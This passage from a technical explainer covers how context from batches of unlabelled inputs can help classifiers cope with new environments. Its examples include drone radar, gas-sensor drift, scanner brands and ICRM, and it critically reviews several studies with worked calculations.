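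The launch article also claims that RfAI-3 leaves adversaries "no exploitable gap". But it says that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable resist this kind of detection, since they don't need a radio link to the operator, and that the receiver's frequency range ends at 7.2 GHz. It doesn't give the number of unfamiliar drones tested, the share detected or the rate of false alarms. Military & Aerospace Electronics adds no test results to the company's description. RfAI-3 may well improve on a pure library, but these claims don't show by how much.

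The company makes a stronger case that libraries go out of date quickly. It cites 413 new unmanned aircraft systems that Ukraine's defence ministry codified in the first half of 2026, or more than two a day. The ministry has a record of these systems, so the number shows how fast a library would have to grow rather than how many hostile drones a library is missing.

A convincing test would use drones the developers had never seen. An independent tester could fly 30 such models amid ordinary Wi-Fi and phone traffic, and count missed drones and false alarms per hour. If the software flagged all 30, the true miss rate for drones of this kind could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. An adversary could do more damage than this average suggests by choosing the type of drone the software is most likely to miss.

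### When two sensors miss the same object

One way to check an unfamiliar radio signal is to add other sensors. Radar can follow an object through the air, and a camera can show the operator what it looks like. If each of two sensors misses 10% of novel objects, it's tempting to multiply the figures and conclude that together they miss 1%. This is correct only if the misses are independent. If each sensor misses a share $p$ of the objects, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

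$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5 and 10% at 1. At a correlation of 1, both sensors miss exactly the same objects, so the second one adds nothing to detection.

Correlation can arise even if neither sensor has any influence on the other. Suppose 90% of novel objects are easy to detect and each sensor misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they are small and made of plastic, and each sensor misses 82% of those. Each sensor then misses 10% of all novel objects. For any given object the misses are independent, but the joint miss rate is

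$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 \approx 0.068$$

or nearly seven times the 1% that one gets by multiplying the averages.

Combining different kinds of sensor helps most when a sensor's own limits cause the misses. Radar, for example, can detect objects in the dark when an ordinary camera can't. Combining sensors helps less when the gap is in the training data. If developers train a camera classifier and a radar classifier on recordings of the same 50 types of drone, the 51st type is new to both. The Tempe car had three main kinds of sensor, and its software still failed to assign a consistent label.

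Sometimes one sensor contributes nothing. For example, an RF sensor that relies on control signals will miss every fibre-optic drone. If the radar beside it misses 10% of these drones, the pair also misses 10%, however well the RF sensor detects other drones.

Combining two sensors can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, depending on the rule for combining their detections. The joint miss rates above assume that the system raises an alarm if either sensor detects something. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless objects, this rule gives a false alarm on 9.75% of them. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25%, but if each independently misses 10% of novel objects, the pair then misses 19% of them.

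Many systems feed all the readings into one trained network instead of combining them by a fixed rule. The network learns how to weigh the sensors as part of $\theta$, so this weighing can also fail on inputs outside the training data. If the camera was nearly always the most reliable sensor during training, the network may keep relying on it in fog.

Developers can measure how much two sensors' errors overlap by testing them on objects absent from both sets of training data and counting how many both miss. Two sensors that each miss 10% of 200 such objects should both miss about 2 of them if their errors are independent, and 20 if they fail on the same objects. Developers can't tell which is closer to the truth from each sensor's miss rate alone.

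### When the sensor itself changes

Instruments can also change, unlike in the examples so far, where only the objects or surroundings were unfamiliar. Gases irreversibly alter the metal-oxide sensors used to identify them, so the same gas can produce a different reading months later. Engineers call this sensor drift. Like a change of scanner brand in a hospital, drift can change how readings relate to labels, so information about the sensors' current state might help.

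Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, tested this idea on measurements that other researchers had collected over 36 months. An array of 16 sensors produced 128 numbers for each gas sample. The samples fall into ten successive batches. The study used five gases: ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene and ethanol.

Their context model has two parts. One reads labelled samples of all five gases from earlier batches, in order, and condenses them into ten numbers that represent the state of the sensors. The other combines these ten numbers with the new sample to identify the gas. To test the model on batch 6, for example, the researchers trained it on batches 1 to 5 and used samples from those batches as context. They repeated this for every batch from 3 to 10, training each network three times and averaging the results.

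They compared the model with a plain network without context and with an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different earlier batch. Networks that did better on the most recent of those batches got more weight in the ensemble. The table gives each method's accuracy on the next, unseen batch.

| Method | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 93% | 77% | 98% | 52% | 79% | 93% | 97% | 80% | 84% |
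| Network with context | 96% | 78% | 98% | 81% | 84% | 89% | 98% | 80% | 88% |
| Ensemble without context | 91% | 77% | 97% | 91% | 77% | 84% | 86% | 71% | 84% |

Context raises mean accuracy from 84% to 88%, removing about a quarter of the errors. But more than four-fifths of that gain comes from batch 6. Without that batch, the plain network averages 88.1% and the context model 89.0%. The ensemble scored 91% on batch 6 without context, so the plain network's failure there doesn't show that handling the drift requires information about the sensors' state.

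The comparison has other weaknesses. The context model has 136,275 parameters and the plain network has 7,575, so they differ in size as well as in the information they receive. Results also varied a lot between versions of the context model. A smaller version, which averages the context samples for each gas, scored 95% on batch 6 but 70% on batch 7. With three training runs per network and eight test batches, an average gain of four points is weak evidence for a general advantage.

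Warner and colleagues show how a recogniser could use history to correct for changes in its sensors. Their model needs labelled samples from earlier batches, but none from the batch it is tested on. Somebody therefore has to expose the sensors to known gases from time to time, and the context contains no direct information about anything that has happened to the sensors since the last exposure.

The experiment also does not test unknown gases. The original data included a sixth gas, toluene, but the researchers removed it because it was absent from three of the batches and their model needed every gas in every batch of context. If given a gas other than the five it was trained on, the model would still label it as one of those five.

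## When can context help in principle?

The gas-sensor experiment suggests that context can make a classifier more accurate, but a four-point gain that comes mostly from one batch isn't conclusive. Probability theory can show what must be true for context to help at all, though it can't predict how much context will help in a particular case.

### Context as a prior

Suppose a radar picks up a small flying object that is either a drone or a bird. The reading favours "drone" by 4 to 1, meaning that drones produce such readings four times as often as birds do. By Bayes' rule, the odds also depend on how common drones are:

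$$\frac{P(\text{drone} \mid x, c)}{P(\text{bird} \mid x, c)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{drone})}{P(x \mid \text{bird})} \times \frac{P(\text{drone} \mid c)}{P(\text{bird} \mid c)}$$

Here $x$ is the reading and $c$ is the context, which is the place. The formula assumes that the place affects how common drones and birds are but not how they look on radar. If 1 track in 100 is a drone, the odds of a drone are 4 × 1/99, a probability of about 4%. If half the tracks are drones, the probability is 80%. The reading is the same in both places, but the best label changes from "bird" to "drone".

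The last factor in the formula comes from the prior, the probability of each label before the radar reading. An outdated prior can cause errors. If the 1% prior for drones comes from last year's records and drones are now as common as birds, the system will label these tracks "bird" with 96% confidence and be wrong four times out of five. Five independent readings that each favour "drone" by 4 to 1 can correct this, because together they favour it by 1,024 to 1, which raises the probability of a drone to 91% even with the old prior. But successive readings of one object are rarely independent, since a bird that looks like a drone once will probably do so again.

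Context can shift probability among the labels on a system's list, but it can't by itself identify a class that isn't there. If the object is a weather balloon and "balloon" isn't on the list, that label has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so the probability stays at zero whatever the context.

Adding the label "other" with a small prior could at best flag the balloon as unknown. Applying Bayes' rule would then also require the probability of each reading for an object of unknown kind, which nobody knows.

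### Estimating the prior from unlabelled inputs

A system can sometimes update its prior without new records. Suppose the radar software marks each track as either drone-like or bird-like, and that 80% of drones and 20% of birds come out drone-like. This gives the same 4 to 1. If a share $\pi$ of all tracks are drones, the share that come out drone-like is

$$r = 0.8\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.2 + 0.6\pi$$

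$r$ is 20.6% at a site where 1% of tracks are drones, and 50% at a site where half are. The system can estimate $\pi$ by counting drone-like tracks and solving the equation, without knowing what any of the tracks are. With 100 tracks, the estimate has a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points, which is easily small enough to tell the two sites apart.

This works only if the 80% and 20% rates hold at every site. Suppose a new site has no drones, but the system classifies half of the local birds as drone-like. $r$ is again 50%, so the system estimates that half the tracks are drones and gives each drone-like bird an 80% probability of being a drone. More unlabelled tracks would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it.

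### The conditions for a gain

Müller and colleagues asked more generally when a batch of unlabelled inputs can improve a prediction. In their hospital example, the input $X$ is a magnetic resonance image, the label $Y$ is the disease and the environment $E$ is the brand of scanner. The context $S$ is a set of other images from the same environment. Context helps only if

$$I(Y; S \mid X) > 0$$

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much $S$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, on average, for someone who already knows $X$. It is zero if the other images add no information about $Y$ beyond what $X$ provides.

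The researchers prove that this requires two further conditions:

$$I(E; S \mid X) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(Y; E \mid X) > 0$$

The left condition means that the other images contain information about the scanner that the patient's own image doesn't. The right condition means that, for a given image, the probability of disease depends on the brand of scanner.

Both links are necessary because the other images show other patients. They are related to this patient's disease only through the shared scanner, so any information they provide about it has to pass from $S$ to $E$ and from $E$ to $Y$.

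In an invented example, two scanner brands, A and B, supply equal numbers of images with a bright patch. Of the patients with these images, 90% have the disease on brand A, but only 20% on brand B, because brand B makes all tissue look brighter. If a classifier is given one image without the brand, its best strategy is to answer "disease" every time, which is right 55% of the time. If it is also given the brand, it can answer "disease" for A and "healthy" for B and be right 85% of the time.

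Now suppose that each scanner brand leaves its own pattern at the edge of the image. A classifier can learn to recognise the pattern and apply the right rule for each brand, so it reaches 85% accuracy from a single image. The bright patch still means different things on the two scanners, but a batch adds nothing because the classifier can already identify $E$ from $X$.

Context also adds nothing under pure covariate shift. Suppose the scanner brands produce images with different contrast, but any given image implies the same probability of disease whichever scanner took it. Then $P(Y \mid X)$ doesn't depend on $E$, so $I(Y; E \mid X)$ is zero. The ranger's darker forest is another example. But context might help when the species are more or less common in different forests. If blurred hindquarters could belong to a roe deer or a muntjac, the best label depends on which species is more common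 there, and a batch of local photographs might help.

Müller and colleagues use the term "source component shift" for the case where context can help. In this case, the environment affects both which inputs occur and how inputs relate to labels. A batch of inputs can therefore reveal the environment, and knowing the environment can help predict the labels.

### When the two conditions are enough

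Even if both links exist, they may carry different information about the environment. The paper has a counterexample with three environments, which can be adapted to three brands of scanner. Brands A and B produce the same range of images, but a dim patch indicates disease on A and is harmless on B. Brand C produces brighter images, which overlap with the brighter half of the images from A and B, and the brand makes no difference to the diagnosis there.

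A batch can show whether the scanner is a C, so it adds information about the environment. The environment also matters for the label, because knowing the brand would help with dim patches. But it would help only by distinguishing A from B, and their batches look identical, so the context doesn't improve any diagnosis.

The conditions are sufficient if the batch reveals the environment completely. Then anything one could learn about the disease from the brand, one could also learn from the batch, and

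$$I(Y; S \mid X) = I(Y; E \mid X)$$

For example, if the average brightness of 50 images always identifies the brand, a classifier with those images can do as well as one that knows the brand. Müller and colleagues report that fairly small batches were enough to identify the environment in most of their datasets. They also prove that context still helps when a batch identifies the environment imperfectly, under two conditions. The part of the environment that the batch leaves uncertain must be less informative about the label than the environment as a whole, and it must be independent of the batch in a specific sense.

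Developers can check the two conditions before building a context-aware model. They train one network to predict the brand from a single image and another to predict it from the image and a batch. They also train one network to predict the disease from the image alone and another to predict it from the image and the brand. If the second network in either pair does no better than the first, a context-aware model probably isn't worth building.

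These checks require labelled data from several environments, and their results apply only to those environments. They can also give the wrong answer if a network is too simple or has too little training data to use the information.

### From information to fewer errors

Context can be informative without changing any predicted labels. Suppose that 60% of the patients with a bright patch on brand B have the disease, instead of 20%. Knowing the brand changes the probability of disease from 75% to 60% for brand B or 90% for the other brand, which could matter to a doctor deciding on further tests. But "disease" is now the best answer for both brands, so accuracy is 75% with or without the brand.

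Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, worked out how much context can reduce the error rate. Write $f_{\text{pool}}(x)$ for the best label given only the input, and $f_{\text{DI}}(x,m)$ for the best label given the input and some information $m$ about its environment. $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{DI}}$ are the error rates of these two ideal classifiers. The margin $\gamma(x,m)$ is the difference in probability between the two likeliest labels once $m$ is known. Then

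$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; P(f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_{\text{DI}})$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the classifiers disagree and 0 when they agree. The gain is therefore at most the share of inputs on which they disagree, and at least that share weighted by the margin. In the original scanner example, they disagree on every image from brand B, which makes up half of the images with a bright patch. The margin on those images is 80% minus 20%, or 60 points, so the gain must be between 30 and 50 points. The actual gain, from 55% to 85%, equals the lower limit, as it always does when there are only two labels.

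Zhu and colleagues use the term "posterior drift" for cases where the same input calls for different labels in different environments. Their main example is people's judgement of language. When five people rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life," two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A classifier that predicts a person's rating from the sentence alone has to give the same answer for all five, but a classifier that also receives information about the person could vary its answer.

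In most image benchmarks, the correct label doesn't depend on the image's style. A drawing of a giraffe and a photograph of a giraffe both show a giraffe, so one ideal classifier can be best for every style. Information about the style then can't reduce the lowest possible error rate. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that ordinary training is so hard to beat on those benchmarks.

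I find this explanation plausible for methods that use information about the environment. But it compares ideal classifiers, and a trained network may be far from ideal. Even if some classifier recognises animals equally well at all cameras, training on ten cameras may not find it. The large losses at new cameras and hospitals may therefore have little to do with missing context.

A simple model can gain from context even when an ideal one wouldn't. Suppose the correct output is $|x|$, and $x$ is always negative in one environment and always positive in the other. A model that can only fit straight lines needs to know the environment to choose between $-x$ and $x$. A more flexible model can learn $|x|$ itself, so it doesn't need to know the environment. Zhu and colleagues prove that gains of this kind shrink to zero as models become more flexible. An experiment with small networks may therefore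 show a benefit that disappears with larger ones.

### In-Context Risk Minimization

A context-aware model needs a way to extract the environment from the context. Gupta and colleagues object to condensing a batch into one summary. They propose a training method called In-Context Risk Minimization (ICRM), an idea borrowed from large language models, which can infer a task from examples in their input. Given "France-Paris Italy-Rome Spain-", such a model will continue with "Madrid" without changing its parameters.

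ICRM training repeats four steps:

1. The program picks one training environment at random, such as a camera site.
2. It draws $t$ labelled examples from that environment and puts them in a sequence.
3. For each example, the network predicts the label from that input and all the earlier inputs in the sequence. It doesn't see the earlier labels.
4. The program adds up the errors over the sequence and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

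The first example in each sequence has no context, so the network also learns to predict without any. When the network is used at a new site, each unlabelled input is added to the context for the next, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The network is a transformer, the type behind large language models, which weights each earlier input by its relevance to the current one. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) formalizes the general idea as a trained network that maps the distribution of inputs in the context to a prediction function, then applies that function to the new input.

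With no context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as the ideal predictor from ordinary training. With a long context from one of the training environments, it approaches the best predictor for that environment. In symbols,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} H(Y \mid X, C_t) = H(Y \mid X, E)$$

Here $C_t$ is the context and $H$ is the lowest average log loss, the error measure used in training, that any predictor can achieve with the given information. The theorem assumes that some function of the input and the context converges to the features of the environment that matter for that input, which is much like assuming that the batch reveals the environment. The resulting predictor beats ordinary training if $I(Y; E \mid X) > 0$, which is also one of the conditions that Müller and colleagues found.

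In the radar example, suppose the training data come equally from two kinds of site, one where 1% of tracks are drones and one where 50% are. A new track looks like a drone.

| Earlier tracks in the context | Probability that the new track is a drone |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| 10, of which 2 drone-like | 24% |
| 30, of which 6 drone-like | 4% |

About a fifth of the earlier tracks are drone-like, as expected at a site with few drones. After 30 tracks, the ideal predictor gives almost the same answer as it would if it were given the type of site. Gupta and colleagues also prove that, when the label depends directly, in a certain sense, on both the input and the environment, even one earlier input lowers the average error and each additional one lowers it further.

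### New environments and swapped labels

These guarantees cover sites like those in the training data, but the ranger wants to use the software in a new forest. Gupta and colleagues prove a result for new environments under stronger assumptions. They assume that there are two labels and that, in each environment, the inputs with a given label follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own centre and spread.

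Suppose a radar measurement averages 2 for birds and 6 for drones at the training site, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. A fixed classifier might put the boundary at 4. At a new site, something raises every measurement by 3, so birds average 5 and drones 9. The fixed classifier now labels about 98% of the birds as drones.

The algorithm in the proof finds two clumps in the unlabelled measurements from the new site, around 5 and 9. It then works out which clump is birds and which is drones. If the clump at 5 is the birds, the site's description is (5, 9), with the bird average first. If it is the drones, the description is (9, 5). The training site's description is (2, 6), which is 4.2 away from (5, 9) and 7.1 away from (9, 5), so the algorithm picks the closer one, (5, 9), and labels the clumps correctly.

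In general, each description contains the centre, spread and frequency of both clouds. The algorithm labels the clouds correctly if the new site's true description is closer to some training site's description than to any training site's description with the two labels swapped. Equivalently, the true description lies in the Voronoi cell of a training site, which is the region closer to that site's description than to any other description, swapped or not.

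This condition can hold very far from the training data. With one training site and equal spreads and frequencies, it holds whenever drones average higher than birds. If birds average 1,000 and drones 1,004, the algorithm still gets them right. But if birds average 7 and drones 5, it swaps them and mislabels almost every object.

A site with birds at 7 and drones at 5 produces exactly the same unlabelled measurements as one with birds at 5 and drones at 7. No algorithm can therefore be right at both sites without at least a few labels or some other outside information.

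In the published version, Gupta and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists that makes the best possible predictions in such environments, in the limit of infinitely long contexts. They construct that algorithm by hand and don't show that a transformer trained with ICRM will learn it.

Photographs don't follow Gaussian distributions, but the result extends to latent variables that do. These are hidden quantities that the sensor records only in transformed form. The extension requires the latent variables to be independent of each other within each label and environment. With $d$ latent variables, the training data must also contain at least $2d + 1$ sufficiently different combinations of label and environment. For ten variables and two labels, that means at least 21 combinations, and therefore at least 11 training environments.

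Training may also not favour such an algorithm. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies networks that learn regression tasks from examples in their context. The best possible solution to the training problem treats every new context as coming from one of the training tasks, because no other tasks occur in training. In the experiments, the networks became able to handle new tasks partway through training, before they had finished memorising the training tasks.

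In the radar example, this would be a serious fault. Suppose 20% of tracks at the new site are drones, while each training site had either 1% or 50%. About 32% of the new site's tracks are drone-like, which fits a 1% site better than a 50% site. As the context grows, the ideal predictor for the training data assigns a probability approaching 1 to this being a 1% site, so it gives each drone-like track a 4% probability of being a drone. The correct figure is 50%, and the same predictor would have given 58% with no context. A method that estimates the share of drones directly, using the formula for $r$, gets the right answer.

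### Discarding or using the environment

Invariant methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, take the opposite approach to ICRM and discard every cue whose relation to the label varies between environments. In the fox and badger example, an invariant classifier ignores an animal's position in the frame, uses only its outline and gets 90% right in both forests.

The main advantage of this approach is that the classifier works from the first photograph in the new forest, without needing a batch. It also can't misjudge the environment, because it doesn't try to identify it. This is valuable if errors have serious consequences or if inputs from different places arrive mixed together. Developers still have to find stable cues, and cues that are consistent across a few training environments may not hold in the next one.

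The argument for adaptation is that invariant methods throw away useful information. If position indicates the right species 95% of the time in some third forest, a classifier that uses position there gets at least 95% right, while the invariant one stays at 90%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that a system can learn to use such an unstable cue without labels from the new environment, by treating the stable cue's predictions as provisional labels and comparing the unstable cue with them.

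Suppose position is right with probability $q$, and that its errors are independent of the outline's for each species. The two cues then agree on a share

$$a = 0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

of the photographs. At the old cameras they agree on 82%, which gives $q = 0.9$. In the new forest they agree on 50%, so $q = 0.5$ and the system should ignore position. If they agree on only 18%, $q$ is 0.1, and the system should use position in reverse, because the foxes now pass on the right.

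The calculation fails if both cues tend to be wrong on the same photographs, such as blurred ones. The cues then agree more often than the formula assumes, and position seems more reliable than it is. Adaptation without labels also always needs something that stays the same. This method needs the outline to be right 90% of the time everywhere, and the estimate of the drone share needed the 80% and 20% to stay fixed.

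Gupta and colleagues argue that context can itself reveal stable relations. In one of their examples, an output depends on a measurement $x_1$ and on the environment's average of a second measurement, $\mu_2$:

$$y = \alpha x_1 + \beta \mu_2 + \text{noise}$$

For instance, a plant's yield might depend on its own leaf area and on the average soil moisture of the whole field. In ordinary training, a model receives only the leaf area and the moisture beside each plant. If these two are correlated, the model attributes part of the effect of one to the other. When both true effects are 1 ($\alpha = \beta = 1$), the variances within each field are 1, the covariance is 0.5 and the mean square of the field averages is 1, the model estimates the effect of leaf area as 0.71 instead of 1. A model that also receives the field averages gets both effects right, because the rule "leaf area plus average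 moisture" holds in every field. No fixed rule based on single plants does.

The researchers compare this to smoking, which doesn't always cause cancer but might do so invariably once one accounts for diet, genes and the number of cigarettes. They admit that each added condition narrows the range of cases the rule covers. In the extreme, an "environment" with a single smoker always has an invariable outcome, but a rule that specific is useless for predicting what will happen to the next smoker.

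The better approach therefore depends on the change. Zuo and Wang (2026) make this point in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* about cues that stand in for an unrecorded cause. Umbrella sales might help predict road accidents if nobody has recorded the rain, but not in a city where people buy umbrellas for shade. Their algorithm uses a summary of each environment's unlabelled inputs to choose which cues to use there. This can work if those inputs change detectably when a cue stops being reliable, as they do when outline and position stop agreeing.

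Müller and colleagues propose a simpler compromise that keeps both kinds of classifier and switches between them. The system condenses a batch into a summary and measures its distance from the nearest summaries of training batches. If the distance is within the range that covers, say, 95% of familiar batches, the system uses the ordinary classifier, which relies on every cue. Otherwise it uses the invariant one. In a test with coloured digits, the system was nearly as accurate in each setting as the better of the two classifiers.

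A batch can reveal a change that no single photograph would. A fox on the badgers' side of the frame is not unusual, since outline and position disagree in 18% of photographs even at the old cameras. But if they disagree in 50 out of 100, the count is more than eight standard deviations above the expected 18. But the switch can't react to a change that leaves the inputs the same. If two sites have identical radar tracks, but the tracks made by birds at the first are made by drones at the second and vice versa, every batch from the second site will look familiar and the system will keep using the wrong classifier.

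## What have experiments found when context is added?

Theory can show that context is informative, but a trained network might not use the information, or it might improve for some other reason. Context-aware models often differ from their baselines in more than the context. They may have more parameters, for example, or a different training procedure. Three accuracies, all measured in a new environment, can separate these effects:

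$$A_{\text{context}} - A_{\text{plain}} = (A_{\text{context}} - A_{\text{empty}}) + (A_{\text{empty}} - A_{\text{plain}})$$

$A_{\text{context}}$ is the accuracy of a context-aware model when it receives context, and $A_{\text{empty}}$ is the accuracy of the same trained model without it. $A_{\text{plain}}$ is the accuracy of an equally large model trained and tested without context. The difference $A_{\text{context}} - A_{\text{empty}}$ is the effect of having context during identification, and $A_{\text{empty}} - A_{\text{plain}}$ is the effect of training with context.

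### Unseen writers and an unseen hospital

Gupta and colleagues measured all three accuracies for ICRM, their method of giving a transformer the earlier unlabelled inputs from the same environment. They used four image collections. In the first, the model recognises handwritten letters and digits, and each writer is an environment. In the others, the environments are the angles of rotated digits, the hospitals that supplied tissue slides, and different kinds of image corruption. The table gives the average accuracies that their 2023 preprint reports for environments absent from the training data.

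| Images | Ordinary training | Same architecture as ICRM, no context | ICRM, empty context | ICRM, 100 inputs | ICRM trained on mixed contexts, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 79.3% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tumour slides | 68.6% | 50.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Corrupted photographs | 31.8% | 29.7% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

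On handwriting, context accounts for 9.1 points of the gain and other factors for 1.3. The first 25 characters of context provide most of the benefit, raising accuracy to 87.2%. For the writer with the lowest accuracy, 100 characters raise it from 59.8% to 70.6%. Context probably helps partly because the same shape can stand for different characters. A plain vertical stroke may be a 1 for one writer and an l for another, and the writer's other characters can show which.

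The last column shows a control in which the researchers built each training context from many writers' characters instead of one writer's, then tested the network on single-writer contexts as before. Context now added only 3.3 points on handwriting, so the network has to be trained on single-writer contexts to learn how to use them.

The apparent benefit is largest on the tumour slides, where the network scored 90.8% with context, against 68.6% for ordinary training. Context at the new hospital didn't cause this gain, because the network scored 92.0% with an empty context. The first bracket is therefore −1.2 points and the second is 41.9. In the abstract of the version they published in 2024, Gupta and colleagues also attribute the benefit to training, writing that training with context helps a model learn better features.

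Mixing the hospitals in the training contexts barely changed this result, so it didn't depend on using contexts from a single hospital. Gupta and colleagues suggest that on some images the network benefits most from attending to examples of the same or a related class. For one corrupted photograph of a train, the network gave most weight to images of other trains and a bus.

The size of the gain on the tumour slides is uncertain. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy at this hospital is erratic, and each figure in the table averages only three runs. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because training with context also added 8.6 points on the corrupted photographs, where the context itself added 0.9.

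Unlabelled slides from the new hospital can still help a network that lacks these features. The same experiments included test entropy minimisation (TENT), which changes some of a trained network's parameters during use to make its predictions more confident. With 100 slides from the new hospital, TENT raised accuracy from 67.9% to 89.4%. However, TENT can also lead a network to make confident mistakes, and on the corrupted photographs it reduced accuracy from 31.7% to 2.1%.

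### Detecting a new setting is easier than predicting in it

Müller and colleagues first tested context on artificial data designed to meet the conditions under which it should help. The data trend upwards within each of five environments but downwards when pooled. Adding context greatly improved the model's predictions, even in an environment left out of training, and worked almost as well as telling the model which environment the data came from.

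Their experiment with coloured digits instead used context to choose between two classifiers. Their switch uses an ordinary classifier if a batch looks familiar and an invariant one, here based on shape, if it doesn't. The task was to tell digits below five from the rest. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape indicates its recorded label only 75% of the time. Colour indicates it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

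| Classifier | Familiar colours | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switch based on a batch | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switch based on one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

We can estimate from these figures how often each switch used the invariant classifier. If a switch sends a share $f$ of the images to that classifier, regardless of which classifier would get them right, its accuracy on reversed colours is $10.2 + 62.9f$. The single-image switch's accuracy of 14.0% gives an $f$ of about 6%. The same calculation for familiar colours gives about 5%, so this switch hardly distinguished the two settings. The batch-based switch used the invariant classifier for about 4% of images with familiar colours and all images with reversed colours.

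Neither classifier uses the batch to identify a digit, so the rise from 10.2% to 73.1% comes from detecting the change. The rise also depends on a good invariant classifier, which Müller and colleagues assumed was available. In practice, obtaining one may be the hardest part, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found when they chose settings for coloured digits without data from the test environment.

A batch might also look unfamiliar even if colour has not become a worse cue. If this happened in a setting where colour indicates the label 99% of the time, the system would switch from a classifier with about 99% accuracy to one with about 73%.

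In another experiment, Müller and colleagues used weather data to predict how many bicycles people would rent at different times of day. They trained on every season except winter and tested on winter. On winter data, the ordinary model's mean squared error rose from 2.21 to 6.08, and the context-aware model's rose from 2.09 to 5.7. The context-aware model did slightly better in both cases, but the reported uncertainties (± 0.4 for its winter error, for example) are as large as the differences.

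Detection worked much better than prediction. The batch summary separated winter from the familiar seasons with an AUROC of 100%, whereas features of single inputs managed only 58.2%. The comparison is uneven, however, because one detector has many inputs to work with and the other has one. If the single-input scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 58.2% means that their averages differ by $\delta = 0.29$ standard deviations. Averaging the scores of $n$ independent inputs would give

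$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

or about 98% for $n = 100$. Readings from successive hours aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but part of the batch summary's advantage probably comes simply from having more data. A fairer baseline would average the single-input scores over the same batch.

Detecting winter is still useful because an operator could then ignore the forecasts or collect new data, but it doesn't give the model any information about how people rent bicycles in the cold.

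### Opposite results on photographs and cartoons

Müller and colleagues also found two image collections on which context brought no benefit. In PACS, the set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single picture reveals its style almost perfectly, so a batch adds almost no information about the style. Naming the style didn't help the classifier identify the object either. In OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in several styles, a batch did help identify the style, but knowing the style again didn't help identify the object. Both results fit the theory, since at least one of its two conditions fails in each case.

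Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, nevertheless report large gains from context on PACS. Their method, CONTXT, changes the features inside a trained network without retraining it. Write $h$ for the features of a picture, $c_s$ for the average features in the training setting and $c_t$ for the average in the new one. The method moves $h$ towards the first average with strength $\alpha$ and away from the second with strength $\beta$:

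$$\tilde h = h + \alpha(c_s - h) - \beta(c_t - h)$$

If the two strengths are equal, this becomes $\tilde h = h + \alpha(c_s - c_t)$, which shifts every picture's features by a multiple of the difference between the averages. For example, if a feature averages 2 in photographs and 5 in cartoons, and both strengths are 1, the method subtracts 3 from that feature in every cartoon. CORAL has a similar aim, but it penalises differences between environments during training, whereas CONTXT removes them afterwards.

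The researchers trained a classifier on photographs only and tested it on the other styles. They trained another on images from a single camera in the Caltech collection and tested it on images from other cameras. They computed $c_t$ from unlabelled images of the new setting that were not in the test set. Average accuracy in the new settings rose by 8–10%, with gains of up to 20% on cartoons and 25% at one camera. Accuracy in the training settings hardly changed.

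These gains are consistent with the PACS result of Müller and colleagues. A network trained only on photographs hasn't learned how cartoons differ from them, so shifting its features can correct an error that a network trained on several styles might not make. The largest gains came in settings where the network had done worst. Most developers have training images from more than one camera, so they may have less to gain.

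The 8–10% may also be optimistic. Delanois and colleagues say one can choose the two strengths with a small validation set, but the highest gains they report come from the combinations, among many tried, that had the best test accuracy. Someone who had to fix the strengths in advance might not pick the best combination. The method also requires the user to know which setting each test image comes from.

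Using too much context made the classifiers worse. When the researchers only moved features towards the training average, weak settings changed little and strong ones reduced accuracy substantially. One reason is that setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in the formula gives every picture the same features, $c_s$, so the network must give them all the same label. Another reason, according to Delanois and colleagues, is that the best strength varies from picture to picture. Moving features away from the new setting's average, without the other step, rarely did harm but helped only modestly.

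A standard network labelled a photograph of a cow on a beach "French bulldog". Moving the photograph's features towards the average of some farm pictures changed the label to "ox", but only within a narrow range of strengths, and stronger shifts produced "barn". Also moving the features away from the average of some beach pictures widened the range that gave "ox". With city pictures instead of farm pictures, no strength gave the right label. This is a good test of wrong context, but a single photograph can't show how often wrong context does harm.

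*Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (Yan and Guo, 2025) uses the average features of a small batch as context to adjust models that have already been trained. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. The final system also combines several models, which often raises accuracy by itself, so the batch averages may not be responsible for its lead over other methods.

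### Place, time and taxonomy at new cameras

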